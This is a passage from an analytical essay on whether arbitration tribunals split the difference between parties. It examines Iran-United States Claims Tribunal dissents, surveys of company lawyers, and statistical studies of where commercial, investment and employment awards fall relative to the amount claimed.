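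In these two cases the party appointee moved toward the chair. Another case suggests that a chair can even gain power by needing only one colleague at a time. In *Ultrasystems, Inc. v. Iran* (1983), a chamber of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal made a partial award in March. Mangård chaired the chamber, and its other members were Mosk, who voted for the award, and Sani. Nine months later the chamber made a final award on the remaining issues and ordered Ultrasystems, the American claimant, to pay some of the other side's costs. Mosk (1983), in *Dissenting Opinion of Richard M. Mosk to Final Award*, complained that the chair had obtained his "reluctant compromise vote" in March and had now used a different majority to take back part of what that vote had secured.

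Mosk concluded from this that a chair who divides a case into issues and finds a different partner for each one can dictate the result, even though no majority supports the award as a whole. In the warehouse table, the chair gets exactly 5 million this way. Mosk considered this practice an abuse of the majority requirement. But if the chair judges each issue honestly, it is hard to see what the parties have lost. Requiring a single majority for the whole award would protect them from a chair who manipulates the order of decisions, but it would also let each appointee demand something in return for signing.

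Mosk was still making the argument seventeen years later, in *Separate Opinion of Richard M. Mosk* (Mosk 2000). He explains that he joined an award of the full tribunal so that there would be an award. Four other members had each agreed with some parts and dissented from others. Mosk denied that different majorities for different parts could add up to a valid award, so he believed his vote was necessary. He acknowledged that the tribunal might have allowed such awards in the past.

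An arbitrator's vote for an award counts in full even if it is reluctant. Mosk cites *Guinea-Bissau v. Senegal*, a 1991 International Court of Justice judgment about an earlier arbitration. The arbitration tribunal's president had voted for its award but attached a declaration that seemed to disagree with it, so Guinea-Bissau argued that the award lacked a real majority. The court upheld the award. Compromise is also not peculiar to the Iran-United States tribunal. Weber and colleagues refer to a 1991 article by Stephen Schwebel, then a judge on the court, for a detailed analysis of compromises on international tribunals.

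Compromise can also produce a legally respectable answer. In Case A18, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal had to decide whether it could hear claims against Iran by people who were both Iranian and American. Some members thought it could hear all of them and others none, and neither group had a majority. The tribunal settled on hearing claims from those whose dominant and effective nationality was American. One member wrote that he concurred to help form a majority, so that many delayed cases could go ahead, but he also thought the tribunal had mostly stated international law correctly. The middle answer may well have been the best one, even though it attracted a compromise vote.

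These opinions prove that a majority requirement sometimes makes arbitrators sign awards they consider wrong, but not how often. The setting was also unusual, because the two governments were bitterly hostile and people at home might ask the American members why they had agreed to so little. Chairs seldom published similar admissions, so the opinions probably reveal more concessions by appointees than by chairs. An experiment that gives the same case to panels and to sole arbitrators is a better way to measure how much the appointees change the result.

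### What a stubborn appointee loses

Weber and colleagues reply to Reisman that partisan bargaining is uncommon in international arbitration. Citing the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg, they argue that an arbitrator who tries it loses standing with the other two members of the tribunal. They also quote the law professor William Park, who thinks arbitrators on a panel gain more by showing each other intellectual integrity, since colleagues can recommend them for future cases.

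Suppose the chair leans toward awarding the owner 7 million but is unsure about the 1 million of it that covers repair invoices. The builder's appointee says the owner has counted those invoices twice. If the appointee has already admitted several weak points in the builder's case, the chair has reason to take the objection seriously, check the invoices and perhaps reduce the award to 6 million. If the appointee has objected to every item since the first day, the chair may not check them, in which case his partisanship has cost the builder 1 million.

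This reply is stronger under the ICC rules than under the UNCITRAL rules. Under the ICC rules, the chair can award 7 million alone if there is no majority, so an appointee who wants a different figure has to persuade the chair or win over the other appointee, who usually wants to move the award in the opposite direction. Under the UNCITRAL rules, the chair may need an appointee's vote even if nobody believes that appointee. Some critics would abolish party appointments, but parties worried about bargaining could make a smaller change by stating in their arbitration clause that the chair decides alone if there is no majority.

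McLean and Wilson go further and suggest that openly partisan appointees usually cancel each other out, which in effect leaves the decision to the neutral chair. They ask why such appointees should vote at all. If they are right, Reisman had it backwards, and two open partisans would leave the chair freer than two moderates. But the votes cancel out only if each appointee would rather vote for the chair's figure than risk a worse outcome.

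In the earlier example, the builder's appointee refused to sign for more than 4 million, so the chair could realistically form a majority only with the owner's appointee, who could then demand 8 million. If the builder's appointee had been willing to go up to 6.5 million, the chair would have chosen that over 8 million because it is closer to the chair's preferred 7 million. The owner's appointee would then have had to come down to just under 7.5 million to keep the chair's vote. Holding out for 4 million would therefore have cost the builder about half a million.

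## Why do so many lawyers think arbitrators split the difference?

Lawyers who represent the parties don't attend the deliberations, so they have to guess from the award whether the arbitrators bargained, and many guess that they did. Researchers have asked company lawyers about this since the 1990s. Most of the well-known figures show how many lawyers believe that arbitrators split the difference, or worry about it, and only one shows how often lawyers think they have seen it happen. People often quote these figures side by side as if they measured the same thing.

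### Half of the lawyers, or one case in six

In 1997, researchers surveyed more than 600 lawyers at Fortune 1000 companies, the thousand largest in the United States by revenue. *Beyond Baby-Splitting* (Colvin and Pike, 2013) reports that 49.7% gave concern about compromise decisions as a reason for not using arbitration. *Living with ADR*, by Stipanowich and Lamare, compares this with a 2011 survey of 368 lawyers, in which 47% had the same concern. Between the two surveys, the share who lacked confidence in arbitrators and other neutrals fell from 48.3% to 34.2%, according to *Meeting in the Middle*, an ACC Docket article for company lawyers. The worry about compromise hardly changed over that period, which suggests that it is more than general distrust. But a lawyer could have this worry without having seen a compromise award.

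The research institute RAND asked company lawyers about this more directly. *Business-to-Business Arbitration in the United States* (Shontz, Kipperman and Soma, 2011) found that most of them believed arbitrators tend to split awards. According to Weber and colleagues, the question was whether arbitrators tend to "split the baby", and 28% strongly agreed, 43% agreed, 14% were neutral and 14% disagreed. RAND's key findings describe the 71% who agreed as believing that arbitrators split awards "regardless of the merits of the case". If the question didn't include that phrase, some of the lawyers may have meant only that arbitrators often award part of a claim.

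The lawyers who used arbitration clauses most often tended to disagree with the majority. Perhaps experience had taught them otherwise. Or companies whose lawyers expect compromise awards may avoid arbitration, so that most frequent users never held the belief. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it was not presented as a measure of what arbitrators do. *Putting the Baby to Rest* (Greenbaum, 2015) quotes its conclusion that finding out would require "further study of arbitration awards".

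Despite this belief, most of RAND's respondents considered arbitration at least somewhat better, faster and cheaper than litigation. One attraction they named was avoiding unpredictable jury awards, so some may have welcomed an arbitrator who compromises as protection against an extreme award.

For its *2012 International Arbitration Survey*, sponsored by the law firm White & Case, Queen Mary University of London asked 710 respondents in what share of their own cases the tribunal had "unnecessarily" split the baby, meaning that a court would probably not have done so in the same dispute. The overall answer was 17%. Of the respondents, 53% were lawyers in private practice, 26% were arbitrators and 10% were in-house lawyers at companies. The rest included academics, expert witnesses and staff of arbitral institutions.

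Later accounts have misreported this number. Weber and colleagues mistake a share of cases for a share of people, reporting that 17% of in-house counsel and private practitioners affirmed that the practice exists. Wolters Kluwer's *Anti-arbitration* (2012), a blog post, correctly reports a share of cases but swaps the figures for the two groups of lawyers. The table gives the survey's original figures, along with the answers to its question about delay.

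| Respondents | Cases in which the tribunal unnecessarily split the baby | Cases in which the tribunal took unjustifiably long over the award |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators | 5% | 12% |
| In-house counsel | 18% | 33% |
| Private practitioners | 20% | 32% |
| All respondents | 17% | 28% |

Arbitrators know how they reached their decisions, so they are arguably the best people to ask, but they also have the most to lose by admitting to a compromise. They reported far fewer late awards than the lawyers did, even though lateness is easy to check, which suggests that they judge themselves kindly in general. Self-flattery therefore probably explains some of the gap between their answers and the lawyers' on splitting too.

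The lawyers' figures could be too high without anybody being dishonest. To know that a tribunal split the difference, a lawyer has to know what the correct award would have been, and usually knows only what their own side expected. Suppose the warehouse owner's lawyers expected 9 million and the builder's lawyers expected to pay 3 million. If the tribunal correctly awards 6 million, both may believe it split the difference, when in fact both had misjudged the case.

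A year later, the accounting firm PwC sponsored another Queen Mary survey, this time of 101 company lawyers. *Corporate choices in International Arbitration* (2013) lists the lawyers' reasons for thinking arbitration unsuitable for their industry. The complaint that arbitrators "split the baby" instead of taking clear-cut decisions came third at 13%, after cost at 22% and delay at 17%. But only lawyers who thought arbitration unsuitable answered this question, and 73% of the 101 had said it was suitable. The percentages for the eleven possible reasons also add up to 100, so the 13% appears to be a share of all the reasons given and may represent only a handful of people.

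Lawyers have continued to express related doubts. JD Supra reports a 2014 survey of in-house lawyers in which 66% complained that awards are hard to appeal, 43% pointed to the absence of legal rules and 38% lacked confidence in arbitrators' neutrality. RAND returned to the subject in *2022-2023 Survey of Attorney Perceptions of Business-to-Business Arbitration*, for which Pace and Smith told the lawyers they invited that no personal experience of such cases was needed. That is a sensible way to study arbitration's reputation, but lawyers without experience can't report how arbitrators behave.

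### An incentive to offend nobody

The lawyers' suspicion has support from Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, and the economist Robert Cooter, who both argued that arbitrators who want future appointments avoid angering either side. Unlike a judge, who gets paid whoever wins, an arbitrator earns fees only when somebody chooses him. In a passage that Weber and colleagues quote, Posner wrote that an arbitrator known for favouring one side in a class of cases will become unacceptable to the other, and "the demand for his services will wither".

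This gives arbitrators a reason to look even-handed, but they can do so without splitting awards. Colvin and Pike distinguish between compromising within a single case and balancing wins across many. An arbitrator who gave an owner everything in March might give a builder everything in June if the second case was close, and neither award would look like a compromise. An arbitrator who decides every case on its merits may also end up with a balanced record if strong and weak claims arrive in similar numbers.

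Even an arbitrator who cares only about future work has to consider what makes lawyers angry. In one version of the warehouse case, the evidence supports 9 million and the midpoint is 6 million. Suppose each side's lawyers will refuse to have the chair again only if the award is more than 2 million worse for them than they privately expected. If the owner's lawyers expect 9.5 million and the builder's expect 8 million, both sides would have the chair again after any award from 7.5 to 10 million. The correct award is within that range, but the midpoint is low enough that the owner's lawyers would refuse.

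Now suppose the builder's lawyers have misread the evidence and expect to pay only 6 million. They will refuse to appoint the chair again after any award above 8 million, so the chair has a reason to compromise by awarding 8 million instead of 9. That reason depends on the lawyers' private expectations, so a larger claim would affect it only by changing them.

According to Colvin and Pike, the argument assumes that the parties want an arbitrator who will favour them, when they might prefer one who will decide fairly. It also assumes that the arbitrator cares equally about satisfying both parties, and cares more about satisfying them than about professional ethics or a wider reputation for integrity.

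The assumption that an arbitrator cares equally about both sides is the most likely to fail. A large builder may arbitrate ten disputes a year, while the owner of a single warehouse may never arbitrate again. An arbitrator who cared only about fees would then favour the builder, which is worse than splitting the difference. The incentive is more balanced if the owner's law firm has many other clients who arbitrate.

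William Park believes intellectual integrity helps arbitrators both with their colleagues on a panel and in the market. Weber and colleagues quote him as saying that successful arbitrators build their reputations on awards that respect the expectations both parties shared in advance, and on a record of understanding difficult facts and law. Park admits that no data permit a firm conclusion about splitting the difference. He also limits his defence to complex international cases between sophisticated parties, so it may not apply to a small contractor's only arbitration.

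The American Arbitration Association argues in Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Alternative Dispute Resolution (ADR)* that arbitrators who make middle-of-the-road awards may lose future business, because parties generally don't want to compromise on what their claims are worth. The association administers arbitrations and has an interest in defending them, but its argument is plausible as long as lawyers can tell a compromise from an award that correctly grants only part of a claim.

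Arbitrators' reputations may not be that accurate. In a 2010 survey reported in ACC Docket, 68% of company lawyers said they lacked the information to choose an arbitrator without help from outside counsel. They rely on what law firms remember, and a firm that lost badly may remember the result better than the reasons for it. Crude reputations strengthen the incentive Posner describes and weaken the one Park describes.

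### What a chair needs and what a party appointee needs

Party appointees and chairs have different reasons to worry about their next appointment. A party appointee needs only one side's approval to get the same kind of work again. If he is thinking about fees, he will want that side to win, or at least to believe that he did his best for it. In a survey of experienced arbitrators that ACC Docket describes, 88.9% thought that at least some party appointees are predisposed toward the party that chose them, and 27.3% thought this happens at least half the time.

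Chairs and sole arbitrators normally have to be acceptable to both sides, so the pressure to offend nobody falls mainly on them. But party appointees often choose the chair, and those who have sat with a candidate before will know whether the candidate argued from the evidence or simply proposed a figure that everyone could sign. This makes Park's reply more convincing for chairs than for sole arbitrators, who have no colleagues to observe them.

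Some of those nominators may prefer a chair who makes deals, especially if they want something to show the party that appointed them. Institutions that appoint chairs have mixed motives too. The ICC Court reads draft awards and can notice poor reasoning, but the ICC also wants both parties to use its services again.

The same person can also chair one tribunal and sit as a party appointee on the next. A chair who hopes claimants' law firms will nominate him later has a reason to favor claimants, and that would move the award away from the middle as often as toward it.

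### Correct awards that look like compromises

Part of the belief probably comes from pay disputes, where awards usually do fall between the two offers. Colvin and Pike explain that experienced negotiators in interest arbitration move their final offers close to the result they expect. The award lands between the offers mainly because of how the parties negotiated. Lawyers who generalise from these cases would also expect a compromise award on a claim for defective work, where the parties haven't negotiated toward one.

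Weber and colleagues add that many businesspeople expect a party appointee to be sympathetic to the party that chose him. They therefore think horse-trading is built into arbitration, and any award that isn't a complete victory for one side seems to confirm this.

Lawyers are more likely to suspect a compromise when an award barely explains its damages figure. Suppose a tribunal takes forty pages to explain why the builder is liable but only two paragraphs to put the loss at 6 million. Neither side can check the figure, and both may assume that the arbitrators settled on it as a compromise. Even Holtzmann, who had attended the deliberations, complained of such a gap in the Economy Forms award.

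Often the reasoning is thin because the loss is hard to value. In *Sistem Mühendislik v. Kyrgyz Republic*, a 2009 expropriation case, the arbitrators described setting compensation as an "exercise in the art of the possible" and rejected the search for a single correct sum. This was candid, but a party unhappy with the amount could easily think the arbitrators had guessed.

A tribunal can still decide damages in a principled way when the evidence is incomplete. Weber and colleagues cite Mark Kantor, who describes tribunals awarding what a loss was "worth at least" and making the claimant bear the consequences of gaps in the evidence. If the owner claims 4 million in lost rent but has leases and bank records for only 2.5 million, the tribunal awards 2.5 million. Unless the tribunal explains why, the owner may suspect that it cut the other 1.5 million to secure an arbitrator's vote. Weber and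 colleagues recommend that tribunals give fuller reasons and use an independent financial expert when they need help.

A party that wins its whole claim can still feel that it got only part of what it was owed if it has to pay its own legal costs. The loser normally pays the winner's costs in France, Canada and Australia, while each side normally pays its own in the United States, and arbitrators have wide discretion in applying such standards. Respondents to Queen Mary's survey reported that in 20% of cases the tribunal left each party to pay its own costs and half the costs of the arbitration, although only 5% of respondents preferred this approach. An owner who wins the full 9 million but can't recover the 1.5 million it spent on the case is left with 7.5 million. The tribunal could have decided costs this way as part of a bargain, as James Carter suspected, or because an arbitrator followed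 the American custom.

Inflated claims make correct awards look even more like compromises. Suppose the evidence supports 6 million. An owner who claims 6 million wins everything, while an owner who claims 12 million on the same evidence gets half. The tribunal's decision is correct both times, but the second owner's lawyers may think it split the difference. Colvin and Pike suggest that arbitrators who know the field may also take offence at an inflated claim. A tribunal that reacted this way might award even less of the claim, for reasons unrelated to pleasing both sides.

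Weber and colleagues note that some parties inflate their claims to secure a higher award if things go badly. Lawyers who expect arbitrators to split the difference have the most reason to do this. They then receive partial awards, which seem to confirm their belief even when the tribunal never considered the midpoint. Lawyers who claim only what they can prove will see fewer partial awards, which may be one reason why the frequent users of arbitration in RAND's survey were less inclined to believe that arbitrators split the difference.

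## How often do real awards land in the middle?

Most counts find that few arbitration awards land near the middle. Researchers had already been counting awards for fifty years when RAND called for further study in 2011. They usually divide the amount awarded by the amount claimed and see how many results fall near the middle. However, they disagree about what the middle is, and a researcher who compares an award only with the claim can miss an exact split or mistake a correct award for one.

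Weber and colleagues summarise the older American studies, including Mentschikoff's from 1961, several by the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and Stephanie Keer and Richard Naimark's 2001 study of international awards. *ADR Does Not Mean Splitting the Baby* (Boyle and Lewin, 2019) reports the AAA's results for disputes between businesses in 2017.

Two newer studies leave out cases that claimants lost on liability. Queen Mary University of London's *Damages awards in international commercial arbitration* (2020) covers 180 ICC awards from 2014 to 2018. It counts heads of claim, which are separate items such as repairs or lost rent, and the awards contain 284 of them. PwC's *International Arbitration Damages Study* (2023) covers 181 published awards from 1990 to 2022, mostly on foreign investors' claims against states.

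| Study | Sample | What counts as the middle | Share in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentschikoff, 1961 | American commercial awards | Anything between nothing and the full claim | 50% |
| AAA, 1992 | 4,233 American awards | Roughly midway between the parties' positions | 10% |
| AAA, 2000 | 4,479 American awards | 21% to 80% of the claim | about 28% |
| Keer and Naimark, 2001 | 54 international awards | Anything between nothing and the full claim | 33% |
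| AAA, 2007 | 111 international awards of 2005 | 41% to 60% of the claim | 7% |
| Colvin and Pike | 440 employment cases of 2008 | 20% to 80% of the claim | 15.6% |
| Greenbaum | More than 400 commercial awards | Awards classed as compromises | "insignificant" |
| Boyle and Lewin | 2,547 business awards of 2017 | 41% to 60% of the claim | 5.5% |
| Queen Mary University of London | 284 heads of claim in ICC cases | 41% to 60% of the claim | 9.5% |
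| PwC | 181 awards, mostly investment | 41% to 60% of the claim | 20% |

Only the 10% figure from the 1992 study is usable. Weber and colleagues also report that tribunals accepted the claim in full in 40% to 60% of those cases but awarded at least 80% of it in only 25%. Both can't be true, since a claim accepted in full is also one awarded at least 80%. Perhaps 40% to 60% was really the share of the claim that the AAA treated as a midway award.

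A wider middle band catches more awards, so the percentages in the last column aren't directly comparable. If awards were spread evenly between nothing and the full claim, about 20% would land between 41% and 60% of the claim. The shares in the AAA's two recent samples and the ICC sample are well below that, while PwC's matches it. With the same even spread, about 60% of awards would land between 21% and 80%. The actual share is about 28% in both the 2000 and 2007 AAA studies, 29% in the ICC sample, and 54% in PwC's. Commercial awards therefore land in the middle less often than they would if spread evenly, while investment awards land there about as often.

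### Half the claim on average

In Keer and Naimark's sample of 54 claimants, 17 received nothing, 19 received everything they demanded, and 18 received a part. According to Drahozal, the claimants recovered 50.53% of what they demanded on average, and the median was 46.66%. Those two figures alone would misleadingly suggest that arbitrators routinely cut claims in half.

Suppose ten warehouse owners each claim 10 million. The average award is 5 million whether five of them win everything and five win nothing, or every owner gets exactly half. In the first case, no award is near the average. The median doesn't help much in telling these patterns apart. It is the middle-ranked result, so with 17 awards at one end and 19 at the other, it had to come from the 18 partial awards.

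The 18 partial awards averaged about 46% of the amount claimed, but they varied widely too, from 10% to 90%. The average comes from the total for all 54 cases, which equals about 27.3 full claims. Subtracting the 19 full awards leaves 8.3 for the 18 partial ones.

Drahozal considered the belief in compromise awards refuted, with three reservations. Arbitrators might still compromise in a handful of cases, they might balance wins and losses across several cases, or the AAA's cases might be unusual. The later ICC results also have two peaks, which weakens the third reservation.

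Colvin and Pike looked for the balancing in employment cases and did not find it. Employees won 24.7% of the cases they brought under procedures that their employers had imposed, and 64.6% of those they brought under contracts they had negotiated individually. Neither rate is close to half, but both combine the records of many arbitrators, and one arbitrator could still have balanced his or her own. Without knowing how strong the claims were, it is also hard to say what rate an honest arbitrator would have produced.

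They also reject the idea that arbitrators give losing employees token sums to keep them content. Only a quarter of the employees who won under employers' procedures received less than $12,770. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The median claim in such cases was $167,880, and $12,770 is less than 8% of that, so some of those awards may well have been tokens.

### When 90% of the claim is an exact split

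If the warehouse owner claims 10 million and the builder concedes 8 million, a tribunal that splits the difference exactly will award 9 million. By the usual measure, the owner has won 90% of the claim, so the AAA would count the award as evidence against splitting. The table shows how an exact split changes, in millions, as the builder concedes more.

| Builder concedes | Exact midpoint | Share of the claim | Within the AAA's middle band? |
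|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50% | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | 60% | Yes |
| 4 | 7 | 70% | No |
| 8 | 9 | 90% | No |

An exact split falls in the band from 41% to 60% only if the respondent concedes no more than a fifth of the claim. Many respondents concede less. In the ICC cases, the respondent's own figure averaged 12% of the claim, which puts the midpoint at 56%. Some respondents must have conceded far more than the average, but the band probably includes a good share of exact splits.

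The AAA's 5.5% figure also includes correct awards that happen to fall near half the claim, so it could overestimate or underestimate how often tribunals split the difference.

The midpoint between the parties' positions can never be less than half the claim, because a respondent who concedes nothing leaves it at exactly half. In the ICC sample, tribunals awarded 40% or less on 125 heads of claim and the full amount on 77. None of those 202 decisions can be an exact split of a disputed amount, so at most 82 of the 284, or 29%, can be. The same reasoning gives a ceiling of 18 out of 54 for Keer and Naimark's awards and 69 out of 175, or 39%, for the awards in PwC's chart. The true numbers are probably much lower, since these ceilings count every remaining partial award as a split.

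Counting heads of claim separately, as Queen Mary did, can also hide a compromise across items. In the warehouse claim for repairs, lost rent and reputation, suppose that two arbitrators make a trade and the tribunal allows only the repairs, which are 5 million of the 10 million claimed. This counts as one complete win and two complete losses, although the owner receives half the total. A distribution with two peaks is therefore good evidence that tribunals don't average each item, but weak evidence that they don't trade one item for another.

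### What remains after liability

Awards of nothing don't show how tribunals choose a figure, because they usually mean that the claimant lost on liability and the tribunal had no amount to set. Excluding the 17 claimants who received nothing leaves 37 in Keer and Naimark's sample. Of those, 18 (nearly half) received only part of their claim.

Some of the full awards may be equally uninformative. If the builder claims an unpaid instalment of 2 million and the owner argues only that it never fell due, the tribunal must award 2 million or nothing. Neither result shows that the tribunal chose not to compromise on the amount.

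Differences in how often employees won also explain much of the contrast within Colvin and Pike's data. Only 7.9% of employees who brought cases under employers' procedures received between 20% and 80% of their claim, compared with 26% of those with individual contracts, who won far more often. Among employees who won anything, roughly a third of the first group and two fifths of the second received awards in that range, assuming that the percentages cover the same cases.

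Queen Mary's study is a better test because it excluded cases that tribunals dismissed on liability. It also excluded heads of claim that tribunals could settle from simple invoices or an agreed price. The next table compares its results with PwC's, which also exclude losses on liability, and with the AAA's for 2005, which include them.

| Share of the claim awarded | AAA, 2005 | ICC heads of claim, 2014–2018 | Mostly investment, 1990–2022 |
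|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 15% | 3% |
| 1% to 20% | 12% | 18% | 30% |
| 21% to 40% | 7% | 11% | 22% |
| 41% to 60% | 7% | 10% | 20% |
| 61% to 80% | 14% | 8% | 12% |
| 81% to 100% | 41% | 38% | 13% |

The ICC results still show both peaks when claims lost on liability are excluded. Of the 241 heads of claim on which the claimant recovered something, tribunals awarded the full amount on 77 and between 41% and 60% on only 27. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that tribunals don't routinely split commercial claims.

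The investment awards have no peak at the top, probably because investors' losses are harder to value. In the ICC sample, 63% of claims were for sunk costs, which covers money already spent and sums still due under a contract. Tribunals awarded more than 80% of the amount sought on 41% of these claims, but on only 27% of claims for lost profits and other future income, which depend on forecasts. In PwC's sample, nearly two thirds of claimants based their claims mainly on future income, often from an entire company.

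Large employment claims follow a similar pattern. When Colvin and Pike looked only at claims above $500,000, the second peak disappeared. Claimants still most often received nothing, and the next most common result was an award of up to 20% of the amount claimed. Colvin and Pike read this as reluctance to grant large claims in full, although large claims may also be harder to prove or more often inflated.

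The two peaks therefore depend partly on what people claim. A tribunal can check how much an owner paid for repairs and accept or reject the payment, but it can only estimate what a warehouse would have earned over the next ten years. An uncertain estimate gives honest arbitrators more reason to award part of a claim, and it makes it easier for arbitrators who want to compromise to do so unnoticed.

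Investment tribunals can award a small share of a claim without averaging the two sides' figures. Suppose an investor spends 30 million on a mine that never opens and claims 200 million in future profits. A tribunal that finds the forecasts too speculative may value the investment by its cost instead and award 30 million, which is 15% of the claim. According to PwC, tribunals typically reject forecasts when the business is new or has too short a record. They relied mainly on future income in 46% of cases and on past costs in 31%.

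In PwC's distribution, tribunals awarded 40% or less of the claim in 96 of 175 cases, and the most common result was between 1% and 20%. This doesn't fit well with a 2013 article by Alex Lo, quoted by Weber and colleagues, which said that ICSID tribunals seemed to take the middle ground between the two sides' numbers. If tribunals routinely did that, awards of 40% or less would be rare, since the midpoint is at least half the claim.

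### Between the two experts

A better measure would place each award on a scale between the figures that the two sides' experts put forward:

position = (award − respondent's figure) ÷ (claimant's figure − respondent's figure)

A position of 0 means the tribunal adopted the respondent's figure, 1 means it adopted the claimant's, and 0.5 is an exact split. If the owner's expert says 10 million and the builder's says 8 million, an award of 9 million has a position of 0.5 rather than counting as a 90% win.

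Queen Mary and PwC both collected figures from claimants and respondents, but they published averages rather than a position for each award, so they allow only a rough estimate. When both sides in the ICC cases had experts, tribunals awarded 41% of the claim on average. The respondent's figure was about 12%, which gives a position of 0.33. PwC's averages also give 0.33, with the award at 40% and the respondent's figure, where the respondent gave one, at 10%. On average, tribunals ended up about a third of the way from the respondent's figure to the claimant's.

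An average award of 41% of the claim is too low for tribunals that always choose the midpoint, since with respondents at 12%, they would average 56%. But tribunals could still have leaned toward the midpoint. In the formula for the midpoint weight, an average award of 41% implies a weight of 0 if the evidence supported 41% on average, and a weight of one half if it supported only 26%. Nobody outside the tribunals knows which is closer to the truth.

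The average position can also mislead. For the whole ICC sample it is 0.47, which looks like almost perfect splitting even though fewer than one in ten heads of claim fell in the middle band. Researchers would have to publish the positions case by case to show how often awards land in the middle.

One comparison in the ICC data counts against simple averaging. Tribunals awarded 69% of the claim when only the claimant had an expert, but 41% when the respondent had one too. A tribunal that averaged the two sides' figures would give the respondent's figure the same weight whether or not an expert had defended it, so the expert's report would reduce the award only if it lowered that figure. The comparison rests on 29 cases of the first kind and 64 of the second. Queen Mary University of London also acknowledges that respondents with weak cases may be less willing to put forward an expert.

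Experts often reach different damages figures because they receive different instructions. Suppose the parties dispute whether the contract limits the builder's liability to 2 million. The builder's expert assumes that it does and reports 2 million, while the owner's expert assumes that it doesn't and reports 10 million. Once the tribunal has interpreted the clause, one report is largely irrelevant, and the award will probably be close to the figure in the other. PwC gives a similar explanation for investment cases, where experts may assume that the state took the property lawfully or unlawfully. Damages can therefore be close to all-or-nothing even after the claimant has won on liability.

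Weak evidence may also explain partial awards. When ICC tribunals complained that a claim lacked evidence, the claimant recovered 39% of its total claims on average, compared with 55% across all 180 awards. We would expect this difference if tribunals reduced claims because claimants had failed to prove them. However, a tribunal that had agreed on a lower figure as a compromise would also need to give a reason in its award, and could easily cite a lack of evidence.

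### Who does the counting

Many of these numbers come from organisations with a commercial interest in arbitration. Boyle and Lewin work for the AAA and wrote their article to correct what company lawyers believe. AAA-ICDR says the 2017 results show decisions "clearly in favor of one party" in over 94.5% of cases. But it counts every award outside the range of 41% to 60% of the amount claimed, so a builder who has to pay 4 million on a claim of 10 million would count as a clear winner.

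PwC sells expert evidence, and it supported Queen Mary's study, which found that respondents do worse without an expert. PwC's commercial interest makes the labels less reliable than the counts, but it doesn't make either organisation's numbers wrong. Colvin and Pike, academics who worked from the AAA's files, also found two peaks.

Settlements distort the samples in a different way, because a case that settles never produces a contested award. In *The Repeat Appointment Factor*, Kapeliuk (2010) examined 105 concluded ICSID cases in which at least one arbitrator was a regular. Only 50 ended in an award on the merits, while 35 settled. The rest ended on jurisdictional grounds or because the parties dropped them.

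The cases missing from counts of awards are probably not typical, because parties who expect the same result tend to settle. They may expect it because the evidence points to that result, or because they think their arbitrator always splits the difference. The counts may therefore understate how often arbitrators would compromise if every case went to a decision.

### Three arbitrators or one

None of the percentages in the first table tests whether chairs split the difference, because none compares tribunals of three with sole arbitrators in similar disputes. The ICC sample probably contains many awards of both kinds, since about two in five ICC cases now go to a sole arbitrator. If sole arbitrators made most of the awards at the two extremes and tribunals of three made most of those in the middle, the combined figures would not show it.

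Greenbaum found that compromise awards were more likely in disputes between two companies than in disputes involving a consumer, although still rare. Disputes between companies are probably also more likely to go to three arbitrators, but they differ from consumer disputes in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about chairs. He also found that former judges were no less likely to compromise than arbitrators who had been practising lawyers.

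PwC's sample is better suited to this question, because almost all of its tribunals had three members. ICSID administered about 70% of the cases, and an ICSID chair, unlike an ICC president, needs a colleague's vote. The investment awards, unlike the others, also have no peak at the top of the range, as one might expect if needing a majority pushes chairs to compromise. But the difficulty of valuing investors' losses would also explain this pattern, and the published figures can't separate the two explanations.

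The ICC could help separate them. It gave Queen Mary's researchers access to more than 700 confidential awards, and those files should record how many arbitrators decided each case. A study could take claims of similar size and type and compare where sole arbitrators and tribunals of three set their awards between the two experts' figures. Matching claims by size would matter because the ICC reserves three arbitrators for disputes that warrant the expense, and large claims are less likely to succeed in full whoever decides them.

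Kapeliuk's study is the only one here that examines the individual arbitrator's role. She identified 26 people who had received at least four appointments in ICSID cases that began after 1993 and ended by September 2009. They were 15% of the 175 arbitrators, but 80% of the cases with a tribunal had at least one of them on it. She classified the 43 publicly available awards on the merits by the share of the claim awarded, counting 40% to 60% as the middle. She also compared cases in which one of these 26 presided with cases in which they sat as party appointees.

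Kapeliuk found that the regulars showed no tendency to split the difference, and that as presiding arbitrators they were less averse to extreme outcomes than party appointees were. This is direct evidence against Reisman's claim, and it comes from tribunals that need a majority. Like Reisman, the arbitration scholar Hans Smit, whom Kapeliuk cites, thought that chairs might accommodate their colleagues instead of deciding on the merits.

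This is not strong evidence, though. A tribunal makes one award, so her measure compares groups of cases rather than the arbitrators' preferences. Many tribunals had two or three regulars, so the same award could count for both a chair and a party appointee. Her extreme outcomes include awards of nothing, which may reflect a decision on liability rather than a firm view of the amount. With only 43 awards, a few unusual cases could also produce a difference.

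If the difference is real, experience may explain it better than the role does. When a regular sits as a party appointee, the chair may have fewer appointments and so more to gain from pleasing two well-connected colleagues, while a regular who presides needs colleagues' approval less. If so, some chairs do compromise under pressure, mainly newer ones.

In *Collegial Games*, Kapeliuk (2012) examined how a panel's composition affects the outcome. To test the complaint that chairs split the difference, the most useful comparison of this kind would follow the same chair through several tribunals. A chair who makes middling awards only when sitting with partisan appointees is probably bargaining for votes. If the same chair also makes them when sitting alone, the appointees aren't the cause.

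## Do arbitrators who set pay split the difference between offers?

When arbitrators set pay, their awards tend to move toward the midpoint between the two sides' offers, but the size of this effect varied between experiments. In one experiment, awards followed the midpoint almost point for point. In another, the facts of the case affected awards several times as much as the offers did. The arbitrators in both experiments decided alone, so any compromise did not come from needing a colleague's vote.

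### Why pay disputes invite a middle figure

Bloom points out in *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes* (1987) that there is no absolute standard for a fair wage. An arbitrator can consider what neighbouring towns pay, how fast prices are rising and what the employer can afford, but these often lead to different figures.

The arbitrator also usually knows what each side has offered. Farber and Bazerman (1984), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, note that most labour arbitration schemes admit the parties' settlement offers as evidence, while civil courts exclude them. The offers can be useful evidence because an arbitrator who sets next year's wages has good reason to want terms that both sides will accept, and a union that asks for 6% shows that its members would probably accept 6%. A warehouse owner's demand for 10 million reveals much less about the cost of repairs.

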